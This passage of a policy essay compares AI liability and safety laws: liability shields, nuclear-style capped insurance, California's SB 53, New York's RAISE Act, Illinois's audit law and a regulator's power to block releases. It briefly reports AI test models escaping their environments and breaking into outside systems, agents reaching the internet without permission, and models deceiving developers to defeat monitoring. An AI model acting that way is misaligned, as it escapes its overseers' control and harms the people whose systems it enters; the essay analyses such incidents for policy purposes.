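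It is not clear how much liability discourages innovation. NetChoice (2026), a trade group, warned Illinois legislators that a bill on companion chatbots would "stifle AI innovation". The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that product liability encouraged research by companies up to a point, and discouraged it only when the costs became very high. Vaccine makers reached that point in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several of them out of the American market and Congress replaced most suits with a no-fault compensation fund. Nothing similar has happened in frontier AI so far.

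### Immunity in return for disclosure

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill covers errors that AI products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. If a doctor relies on a model's misreading of a scan, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but could not sue the developer.

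To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The specification contains the developer's instructions governing the model's behaviour. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals plainly how the product is known to fail. A developer loses the immunity if it engages in reckless or wilful misconduct, and claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation can still go ahead under state law.

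The RISE Act's approach resembles a rule in American drug law, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. A professional who knows a product's weaknesses can catch some of its errors, and being liable for them gives the professional a reason to try. But the drug rule mainly protects manufacturers from claims that they failed to warn, whereas the RISE Act would also bar claims that the developer designed the model carelessly. A hospital can't fix a badly trained model, even if the developer has described its faults well.

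The update deadline also leaves a gap. A developer that discovers a serious new fault has 30 days to update its documents, and it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after the deadline. If the fault injures a patient on day 20, the developer is probably still immune unless its silence was reckless.

Still, the Act is fairly narrow. It would not protect a developer whose test model broke into a stranger's computer system, because no professional was serving a client.

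### A shield for developers that publish a safety plan

Illinois considered a much broader liability shield, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed in February 2026. Cutinello describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Tolomia (2026) also reports the company's support in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covered only "critical harms", in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused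 the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report when it released the model.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. But the bill set no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could publish a lax protocol, follow it and keep the liability shield. It could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

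Because of its threshold, the shield would have removed liability for the largest accidents, where the judgment-proof problem already makes liability too weak. A careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people would owe all of them damages under ordinary law, but would owe nothing if the model seriously injured 100 in one of the ways the bill listed.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass and set a "very low" bar. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms and harms to children. SB 3444 never left the Senate, which extended the committee deadline three times before sending the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

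Supporters of such a liability shield can argue that it rewards disclosure without requiring it, and that fear of being found reckless would still deter the worst conduct. Granting immunity to developers who let an agency test their models might also add some safety, because the agency could find a danger that the developer had missed. But California already requires developers to publish safety frameworks, so granting them immunity for publishing one gives the public almost nothing.

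Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits. OpenAI also endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that SB 315's safe harbour concerns compliance through an equivalent standard. This spares developers duplicate paperwork, a much smaller benefit than immunity from victims' claims.

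### The nuclear precedent

A third design keeps strict liability but limits the amount, requires insurance and makes one party responsible. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because electric utilities would not build reactors without a limit on their liability.

The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners bear all liability for nuclear damage to the public. They must also waive most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In return, the law limits what the industry pays for one accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts.

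| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Total under the cap | | About $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

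Owners pay premiums for the first layer every year, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025. They pay into the second layer only after an accident somewhere has used up the first. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount could take almost seven years.

No accident has yet reached the second layer of coverage. The worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, which some did. Few victims of ordinary accidents get paid that quickly, although the last of the litigation went on until 2003.

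### Trout's version for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout adapts this arrangement to frontier developers. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. No one else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance. It would lose most defences, but could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

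Trout argues that putting liability on one party reduces litigation and stops several companies from buying separate insurance against the same disaster. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout suggests that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would not make developers much more careful and would mostly reduce how much AI they build. Compulsory insurance also helps because the company most willing to race ahead is often the one that most underestimates the danger, and an annual premium forces it to face a cost it would otherwise ignore.

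The comparison with nuclear power has limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also draws on Price-Anderson, concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". A meltdown is easy to recognise, but a court might have to decide whether a model that broke into one company "easily could have" crippled a power grid.

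### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make people less careful because the insurer pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer can counteract this by inspecting the customer, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover. Whether accidents fall overall depends on which effect is larger.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the evidence from other industries. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research. The article finds that insurers are best at reducing the risk of rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, who lack the power customers have to punish, to some extent, the maker of a bad product. Insurers also pay more attention to large policies, and will send engineers to inspect a policyholder that could cost them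 hundreds of millions of dollars. In studies of pollution insurance, coverage appeared to reduce the risk of catastrophic spills and leaks but sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution.

Specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of reactor cover, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each site's premium after inspections. A 1981 study calculated from its members' early premiums that they expected one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure.

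Insurers do badly when hiding evidence is cheaper than preventing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about customers' failures. Trout thinks strict liability reduces this temptation, because evidence of carelessness matters less when the company has to pay anyway. Insurers also struggle with harm that appears decades later, as it did with asbestos, and with dangers that nobody has thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

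Insurers also have more difficulty with deliberate misuse. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help is one of the main catastrophes legislators have in mind. Insurance is much better suited to cases where a model escapes during testing. In December 2025, months before the Hugging Face break-in, Trout cited such a model committing major cybercrimes as an example of a suitable risk.

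Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance against named catastrophic risks, with perhaps $2 billion or more of cover each. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects the market would not offer much more than $500 million without help. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers did not.

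Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, given their record in cybersecurity. Trout concedes that pricing individual companies' risk will be hard, but replies that insurers can require specific precautions as a condition of cover. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make the company pay something for the risk it adds.

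### What insurers cover now

Little of this cover exists today. Trout reports that, as of late 2025, existing policies probably covered most of the small AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by a chatbot giving false information, often without mentioning AI. But they almost always excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits were far too low for a catastrophe.

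Insurers have since begun to withdraw coverage for the smaller losses. In January 2026 Verisk, an insurance data company whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion covering any use, development or deployment of AI.

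Insurers have not withdrawn completely. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruption involving AI. Munich Re and Armilla sell cover designed for generative AI, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that other insurers may charge an extra premium instead of excluding the risk. Deployers therefore have some options, but none of these products comes close to the catastrophe policy that Trout has in mind.

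### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, leaving Congress to decide who paid the rest.

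Trout replies that every company already has a cap, the amount it can pay before going bankrupt. If the law sets a limit above that amount and insurance covers the difference, victims receive more than they would from an ordinary lawsuit. This is a good answer for an electric utility, but it is less convincing for the largest AI developers. Trout's 2025 article puts the most that private insurers will cover for one company at about $20 billion, and notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. A $20 billion cap would spare them damages they could afford. It would cut the expected yearly cost of a catastrophe from $50 million to $20 million for the developer in the earlier example, which could pay $50 billion. A $200 billion cap would avoid most of this subsidy, but private insurers could cover only a tenth of it.

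The government could insure the rest, as Trout also proposes, and charge developers a premium that reflects the risk. That would restore the incentive if officials set the premium correctly, but they would find the risk as hard to estimate as juries would under Weil's plan for punitive damages.

Developers could also insure one another, as reactor owners do. Five companies would each have to put up $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer of insurance, and each would then have a reason to care how safely the others operate. But reactor owners have shared this risk since 1975, and Trout notes that they did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident.

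Nuclear power and AI also differ in what the public gets for a liability cap. Utilities refused to build reactors without one, whereas AI companies have built frontier models without being promised one. Nuclear operators that benefit from the cap also need a federal licence to run a reactor. Trout does not think insurance can replace regulation, and accepts that it might discourage governments from developing their own expertise.

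## The case for disclosure laws enforced by state officials

Punitive damages, liability caps and insurance premiums all require somebody to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would prevent it. Supporters of disclosure laws think nobody, including regulators, can do this well yet. A state that wrote detailed safety rules today might require tests that miss the real dangers, and the rules would be hard to change once companies had built their procedures around them. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because that evidence might come from a disaster.

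The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by a group of experts at Governor Gavin Newsom's request and published in June 2025, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers choose their own safety measures because they have most of the expertise. The law requires them to publish and follow those measures and to report serious incidents, so that outsiders can check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53, the California statute based on this approach, as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say it should not be treated as final.

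The report's historical example is the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. Governments acted later than they would have if they had seen the companies' research. Frontier developers also hold test results that nobody else can produce. If each developer has to publish how it tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, for example, an official can see which company skips a test that the others run.

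Disclosure also helps developers learn from one another. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models in July 2026 because OpenAI had announced one, and it found three. With so few frontier developers, statistics will take a long time to show which precautions work, but one well-described accident can show every company what to check.

A disclosure law also makes it harder for developers to abandon their safety commitments. The largest developers had published safety policies before any state required it, but they could drop them whenever a competitor pulled ahead. Anthropic made this argument to California legislators in its letter endorsing SB 53, where it wrote that without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced the letter in its September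 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

### SB 1047 and the veto

California first considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

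Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

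Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, but SB 1047 would have let the state enforce it. The bill would also have directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, including how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol could still have lost in court.

Amendments softened the bill before it passed. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" of safety instead of reasonable care. They also would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. In August 2024 legislators removed the division and the perjury penalty. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency to help issue guidance, update the definition of a covered model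 and set audit standards.

The same amendments narrowed the attorney general's role by allowing penalties only once a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and no longer for careless safety practices alone. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

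Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the group that wrote the California Report.

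The objection about small models also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 selects models by computing power too, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised this objection while the bill was pending, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The California Report had itself cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. A crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company covered by mistake only has to produce some documents, but the law still fails to cover dangerous companies that fall below the threshold.

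### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for a published safety plan and incident reports, its whistleblower protection, and its proposal for a public computing cluster. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the board and the checks on computing customers. Under SB 53, a developer may release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its safety plan allows the release and it publishes a summary of the results.

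Legislators weakened SB 53 further during the summer of 2025. According to the committee's July analysis of *SB 53* (2025), the bill protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. The committee was also adding annual audits from 2030. By September, legislators had removed the contractor protections, the attorney general's power and the audits, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

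A less noticeable change narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The July version would have covered a loss of control that damaged anyone's "rights in money or property", while the final version covers one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in probably does not qualify under the law as passed, but it might well have qualified under the July wording, since the company had to spend money to investigate it and secure its systems. The narrower rule is a serious loss for a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence.

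### SB 53, duty by duty

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers as soon as they start training a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer, so a small laboratory inside a rich company can qualify. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

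A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

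The Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer must explain how it decides that a model is safe enough to release, but the state does not define "safe enough."

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Models that are never released outside the company don't need one. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may include all this in the model card it would probably have published anyway.

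For models that stay inside the company, the state relies on quarterly risk summaries from large developers. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The July version would have made developers publish these assessments, but the final Act keeps the summaries confidential.

**Incident reports.** Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The Act defines four kinds:

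- unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

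If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office does not have to review these reports. The office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, starting in January 2027.

The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to its directors every quarter.

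Employees can enforce these rights themselves. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that speaking up contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. But this section of the law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, and it does not cover contractors, who run some of the most revealing tests.

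This protection might have mattered in 2026. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If that breached OpenAI's framework, a safety employee could lawfully have told the attorney general in May, even though nobody had been hurt and the company wasn't required to report anything.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act also requires smaller developers to publish transparency reports and disclose incidents, but it sets no fine for those that fail to, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

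### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing most of the act's text with language from California's law.

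The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its most important difference from SB 53 is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this office, instead of the attorney general, will receive developers' reports. The office can write binding rules, including rules that require developers to send it further reports or their frameworks. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own.

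New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of their ownership and contacts and paying their share of the office's costs. The version of the Act that passed in June 2025 protected employees and contractors who acted as whistleblowers, but the amended Act has no whistleblower section. Employees will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

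Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the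 developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This restores some of the verification that California removed. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, which the public can't tell from a website. But the Act requires the auditor to check compliance, not to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promises little and does it would probably pass.

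| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Framework and transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
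| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Every three months, unless the agency agrees otherwise |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Implementing bodies | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
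| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private right to sue | Only for employees, over whistleblower rights | None | None |

New York and Illinois require faster reports than California does, but not reports of more incidents, because both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. If California's law did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported within 15 days, the other two laws would not have required a report within 72 hours either.

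The similarity helps developers, which can use largely the same framework in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer their models everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three statutes. Congress could still pass a law that overrides the state laws.

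### A company judged by its own promises

The main legal weakness of these laws is that each company writes the framework against which the state will judge it. Suppose two developers run the same hacking test in a badly sealed environment, and both models escape. The first developer's framework promised to check every network route before each test, while the second's promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk". The attorney general can show that the first company broke its framework, but the second can reply that it considered its safeguards appropriate, and it may win. The first company is penalized because it made the more careful promise, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

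The attorney general has one good argument against the second company. The law penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that says only "appropriate safeguards" arguably doesn't describe how the company approaches anything. This argument is easier to make in New York, where the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The July version of SB 53 required "specific detail", and a court might take the removal of that phrase as a sign that California's legislature was willing to accept less.

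A developer can also change its framework. The statutes give it 30 days to publish a material change but do not specify which version binds it in the meantime. A company might relax a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. Whether it had broken the law would be open to argument, though it could not easily hide what it had done, because its transparency report on the model must summarise the steps it took under the framework and must not mislead.

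Some companies reserve the right to change their safety requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that used such a clause to weaken a safeguard would still be following its framework, even though competition had made the safeguard most valuable at that point.

The laws also leave unclear how serious a departure from the framework must be to count as a violation. The penalty clauses cover any failure to comply, but the Illinois auditor looks for substantial compliance. A missed test might be one violation or one for every model it affected. Business groups warned California legislators that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, and asked them to penalize only material failures and allow 60 days to correct a mistake. The legislature refused the grace period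 but tied the penalty amount to the violation's severity, which should protect a company that files a form late.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders accept that companies write their own standards and argue that this is the right place to start. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the major developers already claim to do, which keeps those that do it from being at a disadvantage to those that only say they do. A legislature that set the standards itself would have to guess which measures work. Because a framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, legislators can expect more from it as those standards improve.

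Companies also face pressure over vague promises, because the promises are public. Customers, insurers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to publish its reasons. This pressure works best on a company that sells to banks and hospitals and wants a reputation for safety, and much less well on one whose customers mainly want the cheapest or least restricted model.

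A better reply is that all three statutes leave existing rights to sue in place, so a company that follows a weak framework can still lose a negligence case. Many American courts let a claimant use a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking those rules does not by itself prove negligence. If a developer ignored its framework, the claimant could point to a precaution that the developer itself had thought worth taking. Unfortunately, this gives the developer's lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague.

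The defenders are most convincing about safety commitments. Before 2026 a developer could abandon one without telling anyone, and in California it now risks a penalty if it does. They are less convincing about the evidence the laws produce, since the year's most instructive accidents probably fell outside the incident reports, and nobody in California has to check that a company did what it published. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, say the state will need to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. New York may be able to improve incident reporting first, because from January its new office can require additional reports by rule, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

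## The case for a regulator that can inspect, fine and block

The state disclosure laws let each company decide whether its model is safe enough to release. People who want a stronger regulator think a public body should be able to overrule that decision, because some harms can't be repaired by the time a court or an attorney general hears about them.

A court can make a developer pay for a wrecked database, but it can do nothing for people who died in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help. If the losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, the developer could not pay for them. Some steps towards a disaster also cannot be undone, such as the theft or publication of a model's weights, because nobody can get every copy back. The last good chance to prevent the harm may come before release, when there is no victim to bring a claim.

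Drug regulation is the classic precedent. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but only a small number in the United States. Damages could have helped the families later, but no court would have kept the drug off the American market while the evidence was still incomplete, as Kelsey did.

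A regulator that can inspect may also prevent harm without blocking anything. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an inspector inside OpenAI could have asked why testing was going ahead despite the warning signs in May.

Competition is another reason. A developer that delays a model loses customers to its rivals, but it would lose fewer if a rule bound them all. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomes the largest companies' calls for regulation but wants Congress to require independent monitors inside every developer. Schiff is a Democratic senator from California, where many of these companies are based. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders in September for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies".

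### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose a finished model would be worth $100 million a week to the public. Its tests suggest a 1 in 500 chance that it will cause a $500 billion catastrophe, and eight more weeks of work would remove the danger. The expected loss from releasing it now is $1 billion. The delay costs $800 million, so waiting leaves the public $200 million better off.

The developer in the earlier example can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If delaying the release would cost it $200 million in profit, it will release the model now. A regulator with the power to block the release can impose the delay that the public needs.

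But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $500 million and the same delay does more harm than good. The regulator has to tell these two cases apart for an event that has never happened, as juries would under Weil's plan for punitive damages. Supporters can reply that a mistaken block is less harmful than a mistaken approval, because an agency can lift a block next week but cannot undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason for a short delay while someone runs another test, but a weaker reason for a long one, especially if no available test would show how large the risk is.

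The tests a regulator would need may not be available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator could start work without those methods, but it would rely on judgment for many of its early decisions.

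Testing one model at a time may also miss the danger. Developers now combine several models with other software and hardware, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that this makes the individual model a poor target for regulation. A model that looks harmless by itself might become capable of hacking once somebody connects it to the right tools. Rules on how customers use AI can discourage them from adopting it because of the cost of complying. An inspector who can examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, partly avoids both problems.

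### Delay, open weights and state power

After thalidomide, Congress made drug companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Other economists disputed how much of the decline the law had caused, but few doubt that approval takes time and that some patients suffer while they wait. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices when they delay a useful one.

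Delaying a new AI model could also harm people who need it. A hospital's security team, for example, might need the model to find flaws in the hospital's network before criminals do. A legislature can set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but the regulator can easily extend it. In 1960, the law gave the FDA 60 days to act on an application, and Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, repeatedly restarted that period by declaring the application incomplete. Her delays saved thousands of children, but a timid or politically motivated official could delay a harmless model in the same way.

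Open-weight models strengthen the case for a power to block releases rather than a power to recall them, because a regulator cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a company sells access to a model through its own servers, the regulator can order it to switch the model off months after release. With open weights, the regulator has to decide before release, with less evidence, and will probably be stricter with open developers than with closed ones. It also has no practical way to block weights that a company in another country publishes. If such a company releases a model with the same dangerous ability, blocking the domestic model only delays the spread of that ability, although the extra months might be enough to fix the software it could be used to attack.

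The most serious objection to the power to block models is that a government can use it to favour companies that support it, or to demand changes to what a model tells people about politics. It can also keep the best models for its own police and armies. Some uses of this power would raise First Amendment questions in the United States, especially where the government forbids a developer to publish weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a power to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment but wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for using it. Such a procedure helps a company that can afford to fight in court, but it does less for one that needs the same officials to approve its next model.

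The case for inspection holds despite these objections, because inspection causes little delay and leaves the company free to release its model. But because of them, a regulator that can block a release needs a stated standard, a short deadline and a court that can overrule its decisions.

### Europe's duties for the largest models

The European Union already has such a regulator. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the Act's computing threshold. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is just as capable.

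The developer then has four main duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
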